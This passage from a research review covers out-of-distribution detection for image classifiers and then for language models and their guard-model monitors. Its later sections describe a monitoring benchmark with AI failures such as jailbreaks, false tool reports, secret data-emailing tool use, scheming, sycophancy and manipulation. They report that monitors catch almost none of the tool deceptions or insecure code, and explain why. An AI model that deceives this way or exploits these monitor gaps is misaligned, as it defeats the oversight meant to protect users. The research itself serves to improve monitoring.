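Pretraining can also make detection worse when the outliers resemble the pretraining data. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-100. As outliers, they used other ImageNet photographs that looked similar to the pretraining images and showed the same classes. The table gives AUROC for small vision transformers. iBOT and DINO are methods of pretraining without labels.

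| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 images, MSP | ImageNet photographs, MSP | ImageNet photographs, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.757 | 0.895 | above 0.999 |
| iBOT | 0.744 | 0.555 | above 0.999 |
| DINO | 0.733 | 0.566 | above 0.999 |

The three networks detected CIFAR-10 images about equally well. But with ImageNet photographs, the network pretrained with labels did much better than before, while the other two were barely better than chance. CLIP also did poorly in a similar test with larger transformers, where its AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.934 for a network pretrained with labels.

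Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the features are arranged. Pretraining with labels pulls images of the same class together, so each outlier class forms a compact cluster that tends to lie outside the regions of the familiar classes. Without labels, the outliers are more scattered, and many fall where the new final layer assigns a familiar class with high confidence. This would also explain why familiarity helped in the comparison by Li and colleagues, since ImageNet-21k has labels.

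Nearest neighbours found nearly all the outliers, so the features still contained the information needed to detect them. But that test may have been too easy. CIFAR images have only 32 by 32 pixels and look blurred when enlarged, so the detector could have separated them from ImageNet photographs by sharpness. AUROC was still high, at 0.96 to 0.99, when the familiar data were ordinary photographs of objects from Caltech-101.

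Because CIFAR images have such low resolution, Miyai and colleagues don't count them as familiar to a network pretrained on ImageNet. Whether the outliers in Fort and colleagues' test were familiar therefore depends on whether familiarity refers to what the images show or how they look.

In these experiments, "out of distribution" means outside the data for the final task, even if the network saw similar data earlier. An app that identifies cats and dogs should decline to label a fox, and it helps if the network has already seen thousands of foxes. Many practical uses need only this, and pretraining does improve detection for them. But a developer may also want to know whether the system can detect something that no part of its training covered, and a high AUROC on everyday objects is weak evidence that it can.

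The opposite mismatch also occurs, where even the task's familiar data are foreign to the pretrained network. *COOkeD* (2025) found that CLIP, without further training, is very poor at near-OOD detection in an unfamiliar domain. With textures as the familiar data, a small ResNet-18 trained on texture images did significantly better. The results from Yang, Kar and colleagues on tissue slides, satellite images and other narrow datasets fit this pattern, since frozen DINOv2 features were worse than the classifier's own at detecting new classes.

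### What is left after scaling

The second objection is that error remains even with the best available features. Li and colleagues tested twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 up to the largest DINOv2 model, with ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers. For each network, they again trained a linear classifier, or "oracle", on labelled examples of both kinds, and measured its error as 1 minus AUROC. The oracle's error fell extremely slowly as the networks grew, and was still over 5% with the largest DINOv2 model.

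For every network, the best of six standard detection scores did worse than the oracle, and scaling didn't close the gap. Much of the gap disappeared when Li and colleagues again used OOD data to select feature directions for the Mahalanobis distance.

Pretraining helped in these experiments too, but it did not solve near-OOD detection. Using the maximum logit, the largest DINOv2 model still accepted 44.8% of ImageNet-OOD images as in-distribution at the 95% threshold, compared with 80.4% for a ResNet-50.

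This doesn't contradict the finding that detectors converge as networks grow. ReSCOPED and the Mahalanobis distance both learn only from familiar data, so both may lack the same information. They could have equal scores even if a detector trained on some outliers would do much better. Barkley and colleagues did not include such a detector in their comparison.

The remaining error looks larger on a newer test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) looks for outliers in ImageNet's own validation set. Other researchers had rechecked all 50,000 images in the set and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of ImageNet's thousand classes. From these, Rozumnyi and colleagues kept 655 that they could identify as belonging to a class outside the thousand. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, which the original labellers had marked as an electric ray.

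The study combined eight pretrained classifiers with 21 detectors. The best combination used a frozen DINOv3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and accepted 64.4% of the outliers at the 95% threshold. A ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters accepted 80.2%. A network about 260 times larger, with far more pretraining, reduced the share of outliers accepted by only about a fifth.

The 655 images are unusually hard, because the people who built ImageNet had already misjudged each one. With the best detector for each dataset, a network called EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of them but only 16.9% of NINCO. Still, the results show that AUROC can be high even when a network accepts many outliers. EVA02-L's best AUROC was 0.842 on the 655 images and 0.927 on SSB-hard, yet it accepted 33.1% of the SSB-hard outliers.

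Rozumnyi and colleagues also repeated the experiment with outlier names, using essentially the same formula as before and eight models that match images with text. The table gives FPR@95 for the original CLIP model, the best of the eight (SigLIP 2), and on average. The first row uses the best of seven scores that need only the familiar names.

| Names available | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | Average of eight |
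|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes only | 87.0% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| Plus 5,000 names from a general dictionary | 80.2% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| Plus lookalikes suggested by a language model | 73.4% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| Plus the outliers' true names | 33.6% | 6.0% | 13.8% |

For the third row, a language model listed 20 close relatives of each familiar class, about 19,600 names in all. These names helped far more than the dictionary names, which had been chosen for being unlike the familiar classes, but the true names helped much more still. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the features are good enough and that the missing part is a list of what might turn up. This fits the impossibility theorems, in which the difficulty also comes from not knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

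### An experiment that would decide

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining generally improves detection, and Barkley and colleagues acknowledge that harder shifts remain to be tested. It is still unclear whether more pretraining would eventually eliminate the remaining errors, including those on things absent from the pretraining data.

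Tests with everyday objects can't show whether large-scale pretraining solves near-OOD detection, because larger pretraining collections also contain more images of the outlier classes. When AUROC rises with scale, the cause could be better features or that the network has already seen more of the outlier classes. Researchers could separate these explanations by pretraining two networks on equally large collections, one of which leaves out every image of the outlier classes. If both networks detected the outliers equally well, having seen those classes in pretraining wouldn't explain the improvement.

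Repeating the pretraining of the largest models would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to find outliers that were unknown at the time of pretraining. In the bacteria test, Fort and colleagues pretrained on classes discovered by 2016 and tested on classes discovered later. The AUROC of 0.775 is a clear improvement but far from a solution. However, the network was small and had learned only from that benchmark's own sequences, so the result is weak evidence about large-scale pretraining.

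Insects may offer a better test, because many species still have no scientific description. *TerraIncognita* (2025) is a benchmark that tests leading AI models on novel insect species. It also describes an earlier benchmark, Open-Insect, which has a separate test set of species that are probably undescribed. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.984 on the Central American part of Open-Insect. But its method learns from additional species as known outliers, so it is closer to outlier exposure than to detection from familiar data alone. The mean also doesn't show how well the method does on the undescribed species.

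Even an undescribed insect may not be new to a network, because someone may have photographed it and posted the picture under the name of a related species. A convincing test would need photographs of described and undescribed species from the same traps and cameras, all taken after the pretraining data were collected. Researchers could then test frozen networks of increasing size on these photographs, without giving the networks examples or names of the outliers beforehand. An oracle classifier trained on some of the undescribed species would show whether any remaining errors came from the features or from the detector.

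## Whether benchmark scores predict detection of what nobody foresaw

The evidence for and against pretraining consists of scores on outliers that researchers had collected in advance. A deployed system may receive something that nobody thought to collect. If benchmark scores don't predict performance on such inputs, a developer can learn little from a high AUROC about the cases where a detector is needed most.

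### How a benchmark is built

To build a benchmark, researchers designate one labelled dataset as familiar and a few others as unfamiliar. They train a classifier on the familiar dataset, then measure how well a detector separates that dataset's test images from images in the unfamiliar ones.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared the test settings of more than 100 papers and found that they did not pair datasets consistently. Their benchmark fixes four familiar datasets and the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets for each. For ImageNet, the near-OOD data are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other classes. The far-OOD data are plants from iNaturalist, textures, and the varied OpenImage-O collection.

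OpenOOD also provides separate outliers for training and tuning detectors, and neither set may share classes with the test outliers. In its first version, the training and test outliers shared some classes.

The table gives some of its AUROC results, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ReAct caps the network's unusually large activations, and ASH removes the smaller activations and rescales the rest.

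| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

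ASH is the worst of these detectors on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The highest near-OOD score on ImageNet was 0.822, for ASH on a network trained with heavily altered images. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are low partly because Zhang, Yang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets into near and far by how hard they were for existing detectors.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) compare detectors on the same datasets in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They reuse OpenOOD's results for older detectors and add results for their own detector, FOLD, which measures how sharply the energy score curves around an input's features. Averaged over all four familiar datasets, the best version of FOLD has an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.863 for ReAct, the best older detector.

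### Rankings that change

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, trained the same kind of network for 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, without tuning anything on outliers. No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12, but with only a tenth of the training data, it beat MSP on seven and ODIN on three. The researchers attribute this drop to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few examples. A ranking based on a large dataset could therefore mislead a developer who has a small one.

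They also constructed two examples in the plane to show that the inconsistency isn't just due to implementation. In one, the outliers lie far from both the familiar points and the boundary between the classes. A distance detector gets an AUROC of 1 and MSP gets 0, because the classifier is most confident far from its boundary. In the other, the outliers lie close to the boundary, with a few stray familiar points beside them. MSP gets 1 and the distance detector gets 0.325. Which kind of score is better therefore depends on where the outliers are.

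A detector's performance also depends on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They found that no detector was best for every recipe. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images.

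Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that networks whose features were arranged similarly tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. But on 47 ImageNet models, their method for predicting good detectors from this arrangement did no better than choosing the same number at random.

The choice of detector may matter less for large pretrained networks, on which Barkley and colleagues found that their two detectors performed nearly equally. This is evidence that rankings need not stay unstable, at least for those two detectors.

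### Familiar objects among the outliers

A benchmark score also depends on whether the outliers really are outliers. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each test set commonly used with ImageNet, looking for objects from ImageNet's thousand classes.

| Test set | Images showing a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
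| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some classes overlapped by definition, as with hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. Other images contained a familiar object by chance, such as a plate beside a table knife.

These errors penalise good detectors. A strong classifier that recognises the oranges behind an unfamiliar bat is confident, and the benchmark counts this as a miss. A weaker classifier that overlooks the oranges gets credit for its low confidence. On Species, familiar objects appeared in over 85% of the images that one strong detector supposedly missed.

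If 41.6% of SSB-hard's images really were indistinguishable from familiar ones, a detector that handled every image correctly would still accept about 40% of the dataset at the usual threshold, and its AUROC would be only about 0.79. Rozumnyi and colleagues reported better figures for EVA02-L, which accepted 33.1% and had an AUROC of 0.927. If the sample is representative, the network must have ranked many images of familiar objects as unfamiliar, which improved its score.

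Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein therefore built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. An average over all 64 classes hides failures on individual ones. The best detector they tested, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often taking them for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, often taking them for bagels.

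A good average score can also hide failures on much simpler inputs. A pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored well on average on NINCO with the same detector. But it accepted as familiar every plain black, white or grey image, which a faulty or covered camera could easily produce.

### New objects or new conditions

Images from another dataset usually differ in more than their classes. They may come from different cameras or websites, or have a different style, and a detector can score well by reacting to those differences.

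Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to isolate the effect of new classes. They took images from ImageNet-21k, which was collected in the same way as the familiar data. They removed classes that contain, or belong to, a familiar class, and all classes of living things, whose labels overlap in inconsistent ways. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the familiar ones, and another six hours checking for mislabelled images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

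The researchers tested nine detectors on 13 architectures. On these new classes, the newer detectors improved very little on MSP, and they reacted more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift. They flagged drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar classes more readily than photographs of new classes at a similar distance from ImageNet. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich didn't change the classifier's answer, but it lowered the image's familiarity ranking by 38.4% under ViM and 39.6% under ReAct.

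A related test in OpenOOD adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of familiar classes to the set that detectors should treat as familiar. With these images included, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 percentage points for most detectors, and from 0.760 to 0.608 for MSP.

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied 15 kinds of severe corruption to both familiar and unfamiliar images, just as fog would affect everything a car's camera sees. On ImageNet, detectors that rely on statistics of the training data fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. A detector that kept updating itself on the incoming images did much better, so the corrupted images still contained usable information.

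A developer who sees a high benchmark score needs to know what the detector reacted to. A detector that reacts to image style may catch a new object photographed in a new style but miss the same object photographed in a familiar one.

### Choosing detectors on known outliers

Researchers choose which detection scores to develop and publish partly by how well they perform on the standard outlier datasets. Over years, these choices can favour methods that suit those datasets, even if nobody tunes a detector on the test images.

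Explicit tuning adds to the problem. OpenOOD's rule against shared classes improves on early practice, when researchers tuned ODIN on the same source of outliers they tested it on. But OpenOOD still takes its tuning outliers from the same collections as some of its test outliers. It uses 20 withheld classes of Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and withheld images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet.

Outlier exposure shows how much this kind of similarity can help. On CIFAR-100, it achieved a near-OOD AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.811 for the maximum logit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute its success to the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD data, its AUROC was 0.814, lower than the 0.829 that relative Mahalanobis distance achieved without training outliers.

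FOLD has one important setting, which controls how far it evens out the lengths of feature vectors. The best value is close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 on ImageNet. The leading average of 0.879 comes from setting it manually for each dataset. When Park and colleagues chose it automatically from familiar images alone, the same version averaged 0.862, about level with ReAct and nearest neighbours, and its ImageNet score fell from 0.880 to 0.839. This comparison somewhat disadvantages FOLD, since OpenOOD allows the older detectors to be tuned on its validation outliers.

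Tuning sometimes transfers well. Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level for ReSCOPED on a single task, telling street numbers from celebrity faces, and used it for all their other vision and language tasks. Performance was close to its best over a broad range of noise levels, so the exact choice mattered little.

### When success on many outlier sets is evidence

Benchmark scores could still be informative if detectors that succeed on one kind of outlier tend to succeed on others. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) found some support for this in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a generator to produce images that look like the familiar ones but make an ensemble of classifiers disagree. Leading models did worse on these images than on standard benchmarks, but models that did better on one also tended to do better on the other.

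OpenOOD's results suggest the same, since near-OOD and far-OOD scores on ImageNet tend to rise together, but the relationship is loose. Nearest neighbours scores 5 percentage points higher than MSP on the far-OOD data and 5 lower on the near-OOD data.

A system's surroundings also limit which OOD inputs it can encounter. Lee, Yang and colleagues make this point, which in effect answers Mukhoti and colleagues' observation that the set of possible OOD inputs is infinite. A self-driving car may encounter an unknown type of vehicle, but it won't encounter a medical scan.

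A run of successes is stronger evidence when it covers more kinds of outlier. Suppose the test kinds came independently from the same process that will produce future surprises, and that a detector passes on a kind if it accepts at most 10% of its images as familiar. If the detector passes on all five kinds tested, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail on at most 45% of future kinds. If it passes on all 64 kinds tested, the limit drops to 4.6%. Testing more images of the same kind, such as another thousand photographs of fur seals, doesn't lower the limit because it adds no new kinds.

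Selecting the winner weakens this evidence. If 40 detectors each fail on 45% of kinds, each has a 5% chance of passing on five random ones. About two would pass by luck, and a researcher who reported only those two would have learned nothing about future kinds. (Real detectors often fail on the same inputs, so the number of lucky passes would vary more than this suggests.)

The assumption about sampling is the hardest to meet. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes deliberately because, as they note, nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might turn up later. A developer can get closer to such a sample by fixing the detector and its threshold first, then having other people collect unexpected inputs from the setting where the system will work. The results should list each kind of input separately, because a good average could hide a dangerous failure on one of them.

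### A million inputs

A detector may be of little use when unfamiliar inputs are rare, even if its benchmark score carries over perfectly. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It flags the other 5% of the 999,900 familiar inputs, raising about 50,000 false alarms. If its FPR@95 is 60%, it accepts 60 of the unfamiliar inputs and catches 40, so only about one alarm in 1,250 is real. A detector that caught all 100 at the same threshold would still raise about 500 false alarms for each real one.

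An FPR@95 of 60% isn't unusually bad. The confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet models did worse on average.

Readers also need to check which inputs a paper counts as positives. OpenOOD counts OOD inputs as positives, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *BootOOD* (2025) lists an FPR@95 of 60.2% for the energy method on near-OOD data, with the 200-class subset of ImageNet as the familiar data. Its AUROC figures match OpenOOD's, so it probably uses the same definition. If so, the detector at that threshold would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and raise about 602,000 false alarms.

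AUROC hides these differences because it averages over every threshold, including many that nobody could use. Consider two invented detectors for the same million inputs:

- Detector A gives 80 of the unfamiliar inputs lower scores than every familiar input, and the other 20 higher scores than every familiar input.
- Detector B gives every unfamiliar input a score that 80% of familiar inputs exceed.

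Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.80. Detector A can catch 80 of the unfamiliar inputs with no false alarms, while detector B catches none until it has flagged about 200,000 familiar inputs.

Benchmarks also contain too few familiar images to test a threshold strict enough for rare outliers. If reviewers can handle only 100 false alarms per million inputs, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.01%. At that rate, only four or five of OpenOOD's 45,000 familiar test images for ImageNet would trigger false alarms, and about one of its 9,000 for CIFAR-10. An estimate of the rate based on so few false alarms could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

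## Whether language models and their monitors notice unfamiliar input

A large language model has no fixed list of familiar classes like the one image benchmarks start from. Developers pretrain the model to predict text from much of the internet, then tune it on far smaller sets of conversations (*post-training*), and then test it for safety. An input can resemble the data used in one of these stages but not another.

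### What counts as familiar

The most literal reading of "in distribution" is "in the pretraining text." *Innovation* (2026) uses a theoretical framework that defines a fact as any statement in the support of the distribution that produced the training documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

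Developers can rarely apply such a definition, because it is hard to tell what a huge collection of text contains. The riddle "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" is well known, and some version of it probably appears on many web pages. Yet *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of a question that may be unlikely in the training data.

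A wrong answer isn't reliable evidence that the input was unfamiliar. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, counted correctly by spelling out the word first. If the two models had similar training data, V3's own limits explain the error better than distribution shift does.

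A second candidate is the post-training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, prefer it for safety work because they think models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly from post-training. A model may have trained on plenty of insecure code from the internet without ever receiving a label that marks the code as harmful.

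The third candidate is the set of cases that safety tests covered. It is the narrowest of the three and matters most for what developers can claim. A model may behave well on a request unlike any in the tests, but its developers have no direct evidence that it does.

### Whether a model can predict its own errors

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then fine-tuned the model, with an extra output, to predict from the question alone what share of those answers were correct.

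The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that a 52-billion-parameter model could usually answer from those it couldn't. The last column shows the results when training also included arithmetic, story completion and Python, but not the school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
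| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor is itself a classifier, and like other classifiers it gets worse under distribution shift. Its probabilities on new tasks were often badly off, usually too low. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to nearly every question.

P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, responded sensibly to new information. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article preceded the question.

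P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, might measure only how hard a question is for language models in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different pretraining data. On questions that only the first model answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for the first model and 0.409 for the second. On questions that only the second answered correctly, the averages were 0.408 for the first and 0.477 for the second. A small part of the signal was therefore specific to each model.

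### Signals inside the model

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) later looked for such signals in a model's activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into components, and found some that were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The components that separated known from unknown entities most clearly were in the middle layers, and they did so for all four kinds of entity.

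These components also affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the model declined to answer nearly every time. When they removed that component's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in larger models.

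The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat tuning, so the familiarity signal seems to have formed during pretraining and then been put to use in post-training.

However, a model may recognise a player's name without knowing his birthplace, if its training data included a lot about him but not that fact. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, so their main tests leave out many of the hardest cases. They also caution that this kind of self-knowledge may be specific to recalling facts.

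A model's statements about its knowledge can also disagree with its answers. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly identified lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it didn't know when the prompt began by asking whether it knew the answer. In another, it said it didn't know when asked the question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made the replies consistent in both examples.

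### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining favours some invented answers even if the training text contains no errors. They divide plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Any language model can then serve as a classifier that labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Write err for the probability that the model generates an error, and err_c for the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid training texts and random errors. Then

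$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_c - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining.

If nothing in the data separates a stranger's true birthday from the 364 false ones, the classifier can do little better than chance, so err_c is near one half and err is near 1. More generally, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would be a very poor model of text.

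Post-training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests favor guessing. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining and one gives partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining is better. At 95%, the expected score is 0.5, so answering is better. This is essentially Chow's reject option, with the penalty for an error stated in the instructions.

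DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though the prompt asked for a date only if it was known. Those trials date from May 2025, and newer models may do better. The question is hard because the model lacks the fact, but it has the same form as many others, so an OOD detector would be unlikely to flag it.

### A benchmark for safety monitors

Developers can also attach a *guard model*, a separate classifier that reads each conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. Guard models are hard to test on unforeseen failures because companies train them on vast safety datasets and would probably soon add any new failure in a benchmark to those datasets.

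Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own guard models on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, includes 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, built on prompts from the public HH-RLHF dataset. They excluded seven kinds of failure from the training data and used those as test sets.

In four of the test sets, the prompts themselves are unfamiliar:

- *Jailbreaks* disguise a harmful request, for example by encoding it.
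- In *false tool reports*, the assistant pretends that a failed or non-existent software function worked.
- In *hidden tool use*, the assistant secretly takes actions such as emailing a user's data to someone else.
- In *insecure code*, the assistant writes programs with security holes.

In the other three, the prompts are familiar and only the responses are unusual. A *scheming* assistant reasons about how to cause harm without being detected, a *sycophantic* one flatters the user extravagantly, and a *controlling* one steers the user towards self-destructive choices.

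The researchers added two OOD detectors, both fitted to safe conversations. One uses *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds the words of a conversation improbable. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations. The combined score is

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

with λ as large as possible without reducing the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. No unfamiliar failures influence λ or the threshold, which flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

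| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
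| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that the two detectors together raise average recall from 39% to 45%. Those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already handled well. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall is lower but the gain is slightly larger, at about 8 percentage points.

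The results behind the average are also uneven. Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy, while no combination in the table catches a tenth of the tool deceptions or a tenth of the insecure code. The best results are on controlling responses, which may be more familiar to the guard model than the other failures. When a language model audited samples of the guard model's training data, it found controlling behaviour in 7.8% of them and each of the other failures in under 3%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the auditor.

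Perplexity misses tool deception because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a typical word carries 2 bits of surprise. If 5 words out of 200 carry 10 bits each, the average rises only to 2.2 bits. If half the words carry 4 bits each, as might happen in a gushing reply, the average rises to 3 bits.

The Mahalanobis detector shares a weakness with other detectors that use a classifier's features. In one guard model's activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses fell near the same line, so measuring their distance added little information beyond the guard score. The detector's relative gains were largest for tool deception and insecure code, which lay further from the line, although recall for both started near zero.

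### Bigger guard models and more varied training data

Scaling up a guard model can help less than adding detectors to it. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors had slightly higher average recall than a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone (36.7% versus 36.0%, including familiar conversations). But the detectors' benefit varies by model. With the largest Gemma 2 model, adding both raised average recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained that model with unsuitable settings.

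They also tested whether more varied training data would make OOD detectors unnecessary. For each of the seven kinds of failure, they trained one guard model on the other six kinds together and compared it with six guard models, each trained on only one of those kinds. If variety itself helps, the single model should catch conversations that all six miss. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this happened for scheming, where recall was 82% compared with 58% for the six combined. For jailbreaks, the single model did worse, at 61% compared with 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the six, because together they can raise more false alarms than the single model.

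### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

A guard model screens for harm and an out-of-distribution detector screens for novelty, and either can occur without the other. Most requests for dangerous information resemble requests that developers have seen many times, but a detector may rate a harmless conversation in a new language as highly unfamiliar.

Feng and colleagues tested the second case by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. At the higher rate, a monitor that blocked every conversation it flagged would have been unusable for Swahili speakers.

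Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's familiar data reduced false alarms to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. This is encouraging for developers who review their alarms, but someone has to confirm first that the conversations are harmless, and the next unfamiliar language could cause the same problem.

A less drastic option combined the guard score with an uncertainty score, obtained by asking an instruction-tuned model how certain it was about a conversation's safety. This raised average recall from 38.8% to 41.2%, with false alarms on only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. But used alone, the uncertainty score had zero recall with three of the six models tested.

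### Modelling acceptable text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, report much better results with a method, T3, that trains on no harmful examples. It models acceptable text and flags whatever doesn't fit:

1. Convert each text into three vectors, using three pretrained embedding models.
2. Draw a ball around each safe reference text, just large enough to reach its k nearest safe neighbours. Record whether the new text falls inside any of these balls, and how many.
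3. Draw a ball around the new text, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other texts under test. Record whether any safe reference texts fall inside it, and what share.
4. Model how these measurements vary for safe texts, and flag texts whose measurements are improbable.

Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful texts and measured how many safe texts it flagged. On OffensEval, a test set of offensive language, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe texts, while the best existing filter in the comparison flagged 51.7%. On a hate-speech dataset the figures were 3.5% and 10.7%. T3 did worse on online news comments, where it flagged 17.2% compared with 14.1%. It was much weaker against some adversarial prompts. For example, it had to flag 58.5% of safe texts to catch 95% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

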